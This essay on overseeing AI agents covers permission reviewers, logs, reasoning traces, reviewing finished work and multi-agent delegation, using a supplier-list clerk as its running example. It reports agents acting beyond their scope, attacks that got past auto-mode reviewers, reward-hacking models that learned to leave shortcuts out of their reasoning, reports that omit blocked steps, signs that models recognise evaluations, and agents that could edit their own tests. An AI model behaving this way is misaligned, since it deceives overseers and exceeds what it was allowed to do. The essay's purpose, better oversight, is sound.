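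Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they tested a different kind of work. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same 128 tasks with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. In the original runs, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54 percent of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93 percent and Qwen Code's 80 percent.

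In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files associated with a range of work tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not say so. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the reviewer allowed it. When the researchers added a sentence about ownership to the request, the reviewer blocked the same action.

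Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
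| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ a little from those of the original runs because the reviewers do not always make the same decision about the same action. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

The written scope reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a reviewer stricter usually reduces one and increases the other. Switching to stronger models did not consistently help. The written scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When they repeated all the tasks with the scope written out, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

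The high miss rates are partly due to missing information. The model did not have the ownership rule, and a stranger who saw only the request would not have known it either. The owner of the files does know it, which is probably the biggest advantage a human approver has over a model. But instead of answering prompts, the owner can state the rule in one sentence at the start, and that covers every action that follows.

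The results make this look somewhat easier than it is, because Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so each was complete and correct. Real users would forget things, as the accounts clerk nearly did with the haulage firm. Neither this study nor the one by Ji and colleagues used ordinary work, where requests may be clearer and unwritten rules may matter less often.

Some errors remained even with complete rules. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run it identified 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the effects to be small or reversible. A company that wants its rules enforced regardless of the size of the harm would have to say so in the reviewer's policy.

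The study also included a separate test with nine models. Reviewers that were given the rules but not the results of earlier tool calls missed 60 percent of the out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4 percent when they could see the results. Without the list that shows who owns each job, a reviewer can't tell from a job number whose job it is. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against planted instructions, so a team that worries more about honest mistakes than about attackers might prefer OpenAI's choice.

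### Results against attackers

The Trajectory Labs evaluation, whose results for unprotected agents were described earlier, also tested the two automated reviewers. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, and that this could change the results.

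Zero successes in 720 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent if future attacks resembled the ones in the test, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to similar attacks. On 26 August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks that worked against one of the same models in auto mode. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, they succeeded in three or four of every five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a determined attacker can succeed.

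This is another reason to keep the agent's access narrow. The automated reviewer may still have a large advantage over human approval. None of the 1,053 testers in the experiment faced a planted instruction, but people who approve 17 of every 20 clearly dangerous commands are unlikely to notice a well-disguised one.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Research on other kinds of decisions had already given reasons to doubt that adding a person always helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

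Hedges' g expresses the gap in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of scores. On average, people and AI systems working together scored 0.23 below the better of the two working alone, a small effect. When people were better than the AI system, the combination scored 0.46 above people alone. When the AI system was better, adding people lowered the result by 0.54.

Pairing people with an AI system can make decisions less or more accurate than the AI's alone, as two tasks from the same research team show. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, but together they were right 69 percent of the time. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the AI again 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at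 judging when to trust the AI and when to overrule it.

Few of those experiments involved the kind of model that runs today's agents. The same three researchers have since built a system that uses AI agents to find and combine new studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI. As before, combinations of people and AI beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second number comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI system by itself. The researchers' checks of the automated work were also small.

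Approving a command is a decision task, and in Anthropic's experiment the AI system was much better at it than people were. Going by the older research, adding people should then make the result worse. In the two-by-two table, however, detection rose very slightly, because the calculation let either side stop a command, so a person could never undo a correct block. In almost all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, by contrast, the person received the machine's advice and then made the final decision.

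If the testers had had the final say on every block and had answered as they did in the study, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have stayed blocked. A warning would probably make people look harder, so they should approve fewer dangerous commands in practice. But Yan found a similar problem. In one group, a model handled some actions and sent the rest to the participant. It sent all seven overreaching actions, but the participants approved 46 percent of them.

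Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules for whether the assistant should do certain things, such as spend money, always, never or only with permission. This group blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. Standing rules protect people from their later inattention only if they settle the question in advance, but the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to prompts.

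People and AI may work better together when they handle different parts of a task. In the newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations that divided the work this way did better than those that did not. The finding is exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It fits the evidence on approvals, where people know things about scope and ownership that an automated reviewer cannot see, and the automated reviewer can check the ten-thousandth command as closely as the first.

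In the supplier example, the clerk's list of confirmed duplicates already sets the scope, so the automated reviewer could handle the routine commands. The clerk would still approve the few irreversible steps, with the affected records on the screen. If there were three such steps a week, the clerk would have time to look up each supplier. Anthropic's testers had no suppliers to look up, so their 13.6 percent figure does not predict how well the clerk would do.

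## Watching and steering an agent while it works

The clerk approves only a few steps, so the agent does most of the work on the supplier list without asking. Suppose it is now going through 50 pairs of duplicates that the clerk has confirmed, and will then mark old suppliers as inactive. The clerk can follow the work by reading the activity log, the reasoning trace or the agent's progress messages, or do something else and wait for an alert.

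### What a supervisor can see

| Source | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Which tool calls the agent made and what came back | Why the agent chose them, and what it failed to do |
| Reasoning trace | Assumptions and doubts that the agent wrote down as it worked | Anything that influenced the agent but never reached the page |
| Progress messages | Which parts the agent reports as finished | Mistakes the agent has missed or does not mention |
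| Alerts | Events that match a rule somebody wrote | Problems nobody wrote a rule for |

If the agent miscopies a digit and merges the wrong record, the progress message still reads "17 of 50 merged", and the trace probably contains nothing unusual. The log contains the wrong number, but the clerk would notice only by comparing it with the confirmed list. An alert that makes this comparison automatically would catch the mistake at once.

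A different mistake might appear only in the trace. The company pays its landlord by standing contract, so the purchasing system has no orders for the landlord. The agent writes "no orders since 2023, so inactive" in its trace and marks the landlord as inactive. The log entry looks just like the correct ones, and no alert goes off unless somebody thought of contracts when setting up the alerts. A clerk who happened to read that line of the trace would see the problem immediately.

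Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues showed that few people read such lines. Instead, some of the programmers noticed when a run took unusually long or needed unusually many messages. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things", including things nobody had asked for. Software can easily turn this cue into an alert. Some agents now work all night, so the time limit for an alert has to fit the job. If 50 mergers should take about 50 minutes, an alert after 90 minutes makes sense.

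### What a useful log entry contains

A bare log entry might read "10:16 merge 1187 → 0412 OK". The "OK" means only that the database accepted the command. To judge whether the merge was right, the clerk needs to connect the entry to what they asked for, what they allowed, what the agent relied on and what changed.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Merged supplier record 1187 into record 0412 at 10:16 |
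| Instruction | The "merge" part of the plan the clerk accepted at 9:40 |
| Authority | Pair 17 on the clerk's confirmed list, using the agent's own account |
| Inputs | Both records as they stood at 10:16, with the same tax number and bank account |
| Effect | Six invoices moved to 0412, total of unpaid invoices unchanged |

The clerk can check the merger in seconds with this entry. If the authority line is empty, the agent acted without permission, and if the bank accounts differ, it broke the rule in the plan.

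The software that carries out the merger should write most of the entry, because an agent that misunderstands what it did will also describe it wrongly. The software should store the entry where the agent cannot edit it. But detailed entries copy bank details and other sensitive information into a second place that the company has to protect.

European rules treat logs as part of oversight. Nannini and colleagues report that one draft standard under the EU AI Act covers logging, transparency and human oversight together, and another covers logging by AI systems. The first was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, so companies designing logs had to work from the Act's general requirements.

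The deployer may not control the log if the agent runs on the developer's servers. Passi and Singh therefore advise deployers to adopt an agent only if they get access to incident records and the right to an independent assessment. A deployer that asks for the log only after a bad payment depends on the goodwill of a developer that may be at fault.

### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh base much of their advice on fieldwork for Data & Society, a research institute, in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory work in a way scientists would accept. They turn pieces of that work into repeatable tasks, run the agents under set conditions, and examine the outputs, traces and logs afterward instead of watching the agents continuously.

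Drawing on this and other research, Passi and Singh describe four components of effective oversight. A supervisor needs adequate knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, developers had put more effort into intervention, and sometimes control, than into knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt takes less work to build than a clear record of the agent's actions.

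The components resemble the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require, but do not include the supervisor's self-control or intentions. Passi and Singh also group oversight into three practices: configuring and guiding the agent before the run (which they call "steering"), monitoring it during the run and auditing it afterward. Dhanorkar and colleagues give a closely matching account, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so the match is not independent confirmation.

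Auditing can find that an agent reached an acceptable answer by the wrong method. In one case, researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved in each condition. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed.

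In an invented example, five flies move at 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 millimetres per second, so their average speed is 10, the same as the third fly's. But one fly doesn't show how much flies differ, and next time the agent might pick the one that moves at 4. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, found the shortcut only when the team reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. A log entry listing the inputs as "1 of 5 flies" would have made the shortcut obvious.

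In the monitoring episode, the agent has to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). It calculates the leg's speed from its position in each video frame, smooths out the noise and labels the leg "stance" when the speed is below 20. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also needs a second file that marks the walking frames.

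Ryo first checks a plot of the fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines do not alternate, something has already gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds and does not require reading logs. Passi and Singh recommend that developers look for cues like this, which an expert can recognise quickly and which bear directly on whether the method is sound.

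However, the plot may not show an important error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so if an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs and the legs still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment. An automatic test, such as checking that a given frame has the same time stamp in both files, would catch this more reliably than an expert looking at the plot. Ryo was also inspecting an analysis without a live monitoring system, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what is worth watching than of whether people can watch it during a run.

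The laboratory debated how much of the method to put in the agent's prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one used more tokens, the units of text that determine a run's cost.

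Rachel's worry matters when the aim is to test an agent. A scientist who just wants the right answer has good reason to tell the agent to average each fly separately. But the scientist has to think of that instruction, and writing out every such detail can take as long as doing the analysis.

### What reasoning traces can and cannot prove

A trace can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. The line about the landlord appears before the landlord's record changes, which may give the clerk or an automated monitor time to stop the agent. A trace also helps explain a puzzling log afterwards by showing which rule the agent thought it was following.

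An agent's explanation of its actions may be wrong. One programmer estimated that agents gave the wrong reason for what they had done 10 percent of the time, and found them so confident that the mistakes were hard to spot. Passi and Singh say that asking an agent to explain its reasons after the event is a poor substitute for proper records.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Models in training sometimes get a good score through a shortcut that does not accomplish the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

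*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, during training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

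In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. It was one small run, so the percentages do not predict how often a commercial agent hides a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

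A deployer usually cannot find out whether a developer has made this mistake. Tests of whether a trace can be trusted may also arrive late. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but the test that showed this did not exist when Google released the model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from tests at the UK AI Security Institute that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

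The clerk can still use a trace to decide what to check in the log. If the agent writes "I checked for current contracts", the log should contain a tool call that opened the contracts file. If it doesn't, the clerk has found a problem. A trace with nothing worrying in it proves much less, because the agent may have left the worrying part out.

### Why more transparency is not enough

Showing people everything an agent does can give them too much to read to oversee it well. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw record was 7,230 words long. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read it, which is probably longer than it would take to answer the question with a list of birthplaces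 and a map.

Even a patient reader of such records may not learn what they need. Passi and Singh say users often cannot tell from them why a system chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or treated one agent's answer as authoritative. The relevant facts are scattered among plans, traces and tool calls, and during a run the supervisor has to find them before the agent moves on.

More information can also make people trust an agent too much. The interface described earlier, which listed an agent's assumptions, made users more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. A long, fluent trace may well have the same effect, because it looks like evidence of careful work even to a reader who has only skimmed it.

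Passi and Singh want developers to aim for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning they should show supervisors what they need to recognise a failure while they can still act on it. The information needed depends on the person. An expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed tool calls, while a novice may need alerts and a short summary. They also suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it.

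This is sensible advice, though Passi and Singh do not test it, and following it gives whoever chooses the cues a lot of influence over what the supervisor misses. The system should therefore store the complete log, even if the clerk's screen shows only three lines of it, so that an investigator with more time can use details that would distract the clerk.

### Pausing, redirecting, restarting and undoing

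A supervisor who notices a problem can pause the agent, which normally then finishes or abandons its current tool call and starts no new one. The pause gives the clerk time to look at the landlord's record, but it doesn't help much if the clerk can't tell what the agent has already done. The pause screen should therefore list completed actions and any still under way.

People can also pause a whole programme of work. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in a cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming, it tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. Live monitoring is much easier to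 justify when an agent can attack strangers' computers than when it edits a prototype for a minute, where watching may be a waste of time.

Redirecting means correcting the agent and letting it continue. The clerk might write, "The landlord has a contract, so check for contracts before marking anyone inactive." This keeps the work done so far, but programmers found it unreliable. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent given the right information still "doesn't get back on track", so they stop it, improve the prompt and start again.

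This is probably because the model keeps working from the whole conversation, including its mistaken assumption and the work it built on that assumption, while a new session contains only the corrected instruction. These programmers also lost little work by restarting, because they gave agents small tasks. The evidence comes from a few people using the agents of summer 2025, and newer models may take corrections better. Restarting a seven-hour run from the beginning would be painful with any model. Saving a copy after each part of the plan lets the clerk restart the "retire" part without repeating the mergers.

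The clerk has to undo the wrong changes to the supplier list before restarting the agent, or the new session will begin with the landlord still marked as inactive.

Stopping an agent can fail in several ways. It can come too late, as it would have at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. It may halt the agent but not something the agent started, such as a scheduled program on another server or a transfer in the bank's queue. It can also interrupt an action halfway, for example when a merger has moved only three of six invoices. Database software can prevent this problem by treating the merger as a single transaction, which either goes through completely or changes nothing.

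Undoing a change is harder when other people have been working too. Suppose the clerk discovers a bad merger at 11:00 and restores the 10:00 copy of the list. If a colleague added a new supplier at 10:30, that record disappears. Reversing only the bad merger would be better, and is possible if the log holds both original records. Even then, somebody has to decide which of the two records an invoice that arrived at 10:45 belongs to.

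### Holding one action while other work continues

Pausing an agent stops its harmless work as well as its risky work, so supervisors are reluctant to do it. The system can often hold a single action instead and let the agent continue with work that does not depend on it.

Suppose the agent starts the 50 mergers at 10:00 and needs a minute for each. At 10:10 it reaches the eleventh pair and finds a €4,300 invoice listed as paid in one record and unpaid in the other. The plan requires it to ask about this, but the clerk is in a meeting until 11:00. The software puts the merger on hold, sends the clerk a question showing both records, and checks which other work involves either supplier.

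| Work | What happens until the clerk answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 38 other mergers | Continues | They involve different suppliers |
| One later merger | Waits | It includes one of the two disputed records |
| Marking unrelated suppliers inactive | Continues | The disputed invoice does not affect them |
| Telling the auditors that the list is ready | Waits | It depends on every merger |

The agent finishes the 38 mergers at 10:48 and starts on the inactive suppliers. The clerk answers at 11:00, and the agent finishes the last two mergers at 11:02. If the whole run had stopped at 10:10, the agent would still have had 40 mergers to do at 11:00 and would have finished them at 11:40.

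Like the plan's other pauses, the hold has to be in the software that changes the records. The software should also check both records again after the clerk answers. If a colleague paid the invoice at 10:30, the clerk may have approved the merger based on outdated information. If the clerk never answers, the merger should stay on hold, because leaving a duplicate on the list does less harm than paying the same €4,300 twice.

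This works well for supplier records because every merger lists the two records it affects. In other jobs the connections are harder to see. A coding agent might keep working on a feature that seems separate from a disputed database change, and the developer might discover later that both rely on the same table. When the developer cannot tell which tasks are independent, it is safer to pause them all.

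## Checking the finished work

At 11:30 the agent reports that the supplier list is ready. It has merged 50 pairs of duplicates and marked 200 suppliers as inactive. The clerk can no longer steer the work, but still has to decide whether the auditors can rely on the list.

### From the agent's message to a decision

The clerk should start from the original request, because someone who starts from the agent's summary may check only what the summary mentions. The request was for one record per supplier and a complete payment history, with no changes to bank details.

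Next, the clerk inspects the changes, as programmers do with a diff. One programmer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they review an agent's code much as they review a colleague's, looking over the whole change first, then the most important parts, then the smaller ones. The clerk can compare the new list with the copy saved at the start and sort the differences so any altered bank details come first.

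The clerk then runs the tests in the plan, such as comparing the total of unpaid invoices before and after the mergers. Inspection and testing catch different mistakes. The total stays the same even if six invoices have moved to the wrong supplier, and the clerk would notice that error only by inspecting the mergers. After testing, the clerk compares the agent's report with the activity log.

The clerk can now accept, repair or discard each part of the work separately. Repair makes sense if there are few faults and the clerk understands what caused them. If the agent worked from a wrong assumption throughout, going back to the saved copy is usually safer, because nobody knows how many other changes depend on the assumption. Discarding 200 changes wastes little, since the agent can redo them in half an hour.

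How thorough the review should be depends on the job. One programmer approves every line of code that will join a larger system, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that rely on the programmer knowing exactly how it works. Another reviews an agent's additions to old, tangled code more strictly than a person's. A third is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only has to work in a demonstration.

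### Why unfamiliar code is hard to judge

A reviewer sees the finished code but not the alternatives the programmer rejected while writing it. If an agent's code waits two seconds before contacting a server, the reviewer cannot tell whether the delay protects the server from overload or is left over from an experiment. The agent will offer a reason if asked, but the reason may be wrong.

Programmers described this problem to Dhanorkar and colleagues. One compared reading an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting, which takes much longer than reading your own. Another wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, but first spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code. Agents also produce so much code that the programmers can't get to know all of it.

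Each repair requires another review, because the agent may change more than the faulty part. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to correct the date format on invoices. The agent edits a function that the payment reminders also use, and the reminders now treat 3 April as 4 March. A programmer who checks only the invoices will see correct dates and accept the repair. If one repair in ten broke something elsewhere, the chance that at least one of five repairs did so would be 41 percent.

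The programmer can review the work again without rereading everything. They can compare the repaired version with the version they last reviewed, find out what else uses the changed lines, and rerun all the tests, including those that passed before.

### Four shortcuts

Most people who work with agents do not check everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that programmers take when reviewing. The researchers at first disagreed about whether these were risky or a way of coping, but settled on calling them imperfect but necessary for a review that is good enough. The interviews can't show how many faults each shortcut lets through, so it is worth asking when each one would fail.

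At least five of the 17 programmers treated the agent's plan as a true account of its work, and one said they "just look at the plan" and don't care what happens in between. This is reasonable when software makes the agent follow the plan, or when a skipped step would be obvious in the result.

Checking the finished work fails when the result looks the same with or without a planned step. Suppose the plan for a password-reset page says each link expires after an hour, but the agent can't get the expiry to work and leaves it out. The page looks right and the link works, so a reviewer who relies on the plan will wrongly believe that the links expire. A year later, someone who gets into a customer's old email could use the link to take over the account. This is a real risk, because the models that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their own plans.

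Programmers also take passing tests as proof that the code is correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code. One programmer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code at all, provided that people take full responsibility for the tests and the specification captures exactly what the product's designers want. Relying on tests this way is reasonable to the extent that a team meets these demanding conditions.

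Suppose a shop gives a 10 percent discount on orders over €100. The agent takes this to include orders of exactly €100, and writes both the code and a test on that basis. The code charges €90 for a €100 order, and the test passes because it checks for that price. Since the code and the test share the same misunderstanding, the passing test doesn't show that the code follows the shop's rule. Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research on agents' patches that passed their tests but did not work.

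Skimming is the third shortcut. One programmer looks over the names, inputs and outputs of the functions and asks the agent about any that seem unnecessary. Another has the agent draw a diagram of how data flows through a large change. Skimming works well for finding structural problems, such as a missing file or a component connected to the wrong place. But a function called "unpaid total", which takes a supplier and returns an amount of money, looks correct even if it ignores invoices in foreign currencies. A diagram drawn by the same agent could leave out the same invoices.

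Spot checks are less reliable than they seem. Suppose an agent marks 200 suppliers as inactive and gets four of them wrong. A clerk who checks ten at random has about a 19 percent chance of finding even one mistake, and would have to check 87 to have a 90 percent chance. Sorting the 200 by the date of the company's last payment would work better, since a supplier paid last month is probably still active.

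Finally, programmers trust agents in areas they do not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were not qualified to judge Go. Such trust may be fine for a small internal tool, where a failure does little harm and the programmer can test its behaviour without understanding the code.

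In Go, two parts of a program that run at the same time must not write to an ordinary map, a common way of storing data, without some protection. If an agent forgot this in a program that serves many customers, the program would work whenever one person tested it but could crash when two customers placed orders at the same moment. Every line might look fine to someone new to the language, while an experienced Go programmer would know to look for the missing protection.

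One programmer gives two different agents the same prompt and trusts their answers more when they agree. If each agent were wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. But both agents may have learned the same outdated advice from the same websites, and then they would often be wrong together. Agreement is more reassuring when the agents used different evidence, for instance if one read the documentation and the other ran the program.

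### What a report leaves out

An agent's final report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose an agent is asked to search two years of invoices for unpaid ones from inactive suppliers, but last year's file is missing. It searches this year's invoices and reports that it found none. That is true, but a clerk who doesn't know about the missing file will think the agent searched both years.

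OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two alignment tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), calls this failure to mention obstacles "blocker deception". Whether or not "deception" is a fair word, the clerk receives a report that leaves out something they needed to know.

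The result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model also gives a more complete account of its work. It does not show how often the omission happens in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model reports more carefully when it recognises a test, the problem could be worse in real work. Mowshowitz expects tests of this kind to become more misleading over time, and so treats even an unchanged score as a sign that things have got worse.

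OpenAI also reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This is encouraging because it takes little effort, and deployers can try something similar with their own agents. But a model may not follow an instruction, and some omissions remain, so the clerk still needs the log.

| The agent's report | The activity log | What the clerk should do |
|---|---|---|
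| "Merged 50 confirmed pairs" | 50 mergers, all on the confirmed list | Accept this claim |
| "Marked 200 suppliers inactive" | 203 changes of status | Find the other three |
| "Found no unpaid invoices for inactive suppliers" | A search of this year's invoices, and a "file not found" error for last year's | Find the file and repeat the search |

It is better for the clerk to start with the log, list every action that failed or returned nothing, and then look for each one in the report. The clerk would miss the error by checking each line of the report against the log, because the log does contain a search for unpaid invoices. Ordinary software can produce the list, but it should take the results directly from the tools because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents sometimes misrepresent what a tool returned.

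The deployer can also set a fixed format for reports, in which the agent must say what it did not finish, what failed and what it assumed. If the agent writes "nothing failed", the clerk has a definite claim to compare with the log. The deployer can test the agent by removing a file it needs and checking whether the agent reports it missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a similar test, "Broken Search Tool", among its tests for deceptive interactions with users.

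### Making work cheaper to check

The small, separately testable tasks that programmers agree on when planning also make review easier. One participant told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when a function has a known input and a known output, "the margin of error is very low". Small changes are also easier to discard. The parts may still not work together, so somebody also has to test the whole.

Tests are more useful if they do not depend on the agent's understanding of the task. For the shop's discount, someone who knows the rule could write down the correct price for orders of €99, €100 and €101 before the agent starts. The agent should be able to run these tests but not edit them, because otherwise it could make a failing test pass by changing the expected answer. A team can also check the tests by putting a fault into the code, such as replacing "more than" with "at least". If every test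 still passes, the tests do not cover that rule.

A second model can also criticise the work, and some of the programmers already use models as judges. The critic should receive the original request and the changes but not the first agent's explanation, which Anthropic's automated reviewer doesn't receive either. It should also back up its objections, for example with a test that fails for an order of €10,000, because a comment such as "This may fail for large orders" leaves the programmer to look for the fault.

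Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, ten of them faulty, and the critic flags seven of the faulty ones and nine of the sound ones. The programmer can then look closely at 16 changes instead of 100. Three faulty changes remain among the 84 unflagged ones, so the programmer should still read any of those that could do serious damage. These numbers are invented, and a team would need to measure its own critic on known faults.

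Better tools could also help. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that a diff could show the purpose of each change and include proposed tests for it. This would give programmers some of the understanding they miss by not writing the code themselves, although the stated purpose would come from the agent and might be wrong.

Review takes the least effort when a program can verify the whole result. The clerk spot-checks only some of the supplier list, but a short program can check all 2,400 records in seconds and confirm that no bank details have changed and that every old invoice still appears exactly once.

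### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are the best case for automatic checking. In a proof checker such as Lean, the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows logically. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however hard it is to follow. In November 2026 Mowshowitz noted the announcement of a Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. If Lean accepts such a proof, people can rely on its steps without having to trust Claude.

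A person has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they intended. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about the zeros of a certain function, which are the inputs that make the function equal zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of one half, except for a family of zeros that mathematicians understand well.

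Suppose someone wrote the formal theorem so that it covered only zeros with a real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that there are none, so any statement about all of them has no counterexample and is true, including the statement that their real part is one half. Lean would accept a proof of this theorem, but the proof would bring the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution.

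To catch the mistake, a mathematician has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. That takes some expertise, but far less work than following a long proof. The mathematician should also check the axioms the proof depends on, which Lean can list, because an author can add an unproved statement as an axiom.

The same problem arises when people use proofs to verify ordinary software. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of payments by date, and asks for a proof that the result is always in date order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also has to require that the result contain the same payments as the original list. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but people have to notice what the specification leaves out.

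### Work with no such check

No tool can check a strategy memo the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. Mitchell and colleagues note that open-ended text often has no single correct answer to compare it with. They cite studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a text was accurate, and an agent can easily produce both.

Suppose a finance director asks an agent whether the company should open a branch in Poland. The agent writes a clear ten-page report recommending the branch. The agent estimates that the market is worth €40 million a year and that the company can win 5 percent of it, or €2 million. With a margin of 30 percent and running costs of €450,000, the branch would earn €150,000 a year.

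The director can check the arithmetic in a spreadsheet and have a colleague check whether the source for the €40 million gives that figure and describes the right market. But nobody can verify the 5 percent in advance, because it is a guess about how customers and competitors will behave. The recommendation depends almost entirely on that guess. At 4 percent, the profit falls to €30,000, and at 3 percent the branch loses €90,000 a year. A reader could easily miss this dependence among ten pages of sound analysis.

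It also helps if the director forms a view before opening the memo. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before reaching their own. The director could write down a rough estimate of the company's market share and what evidence would change it, then compare these notes with the memo. A director who expected 2 percent will notice that the agent's figure is 5 percent.

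A second model could look for weak arguments and missing costs, but it would not know the true market share either. The director could ask a salesperson who has worked in Poland, or sell there through a local distributor for six months before signing a lease.

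## Supervising many agents at once

The clerk has so far supervised one agent, but the company could give the supplier list to 21 agents. One of them, the orchestrator, would take the clerk's request and hand 120 of the 2,400 records to each of 20 helpers. The job would finish sooner but be harder for the clerk to oversee.

The helpers see only the instructions the orchestrator writes for them, not the clerk's own words. A helper that passes part of its work to another agent rewrites the instructions again. If the orchestrator includes the rule against changing bank details in 95 percent of its briefs, and its omissions are independent, all 20 helpers will get the rule in only about 36 percent of runs.

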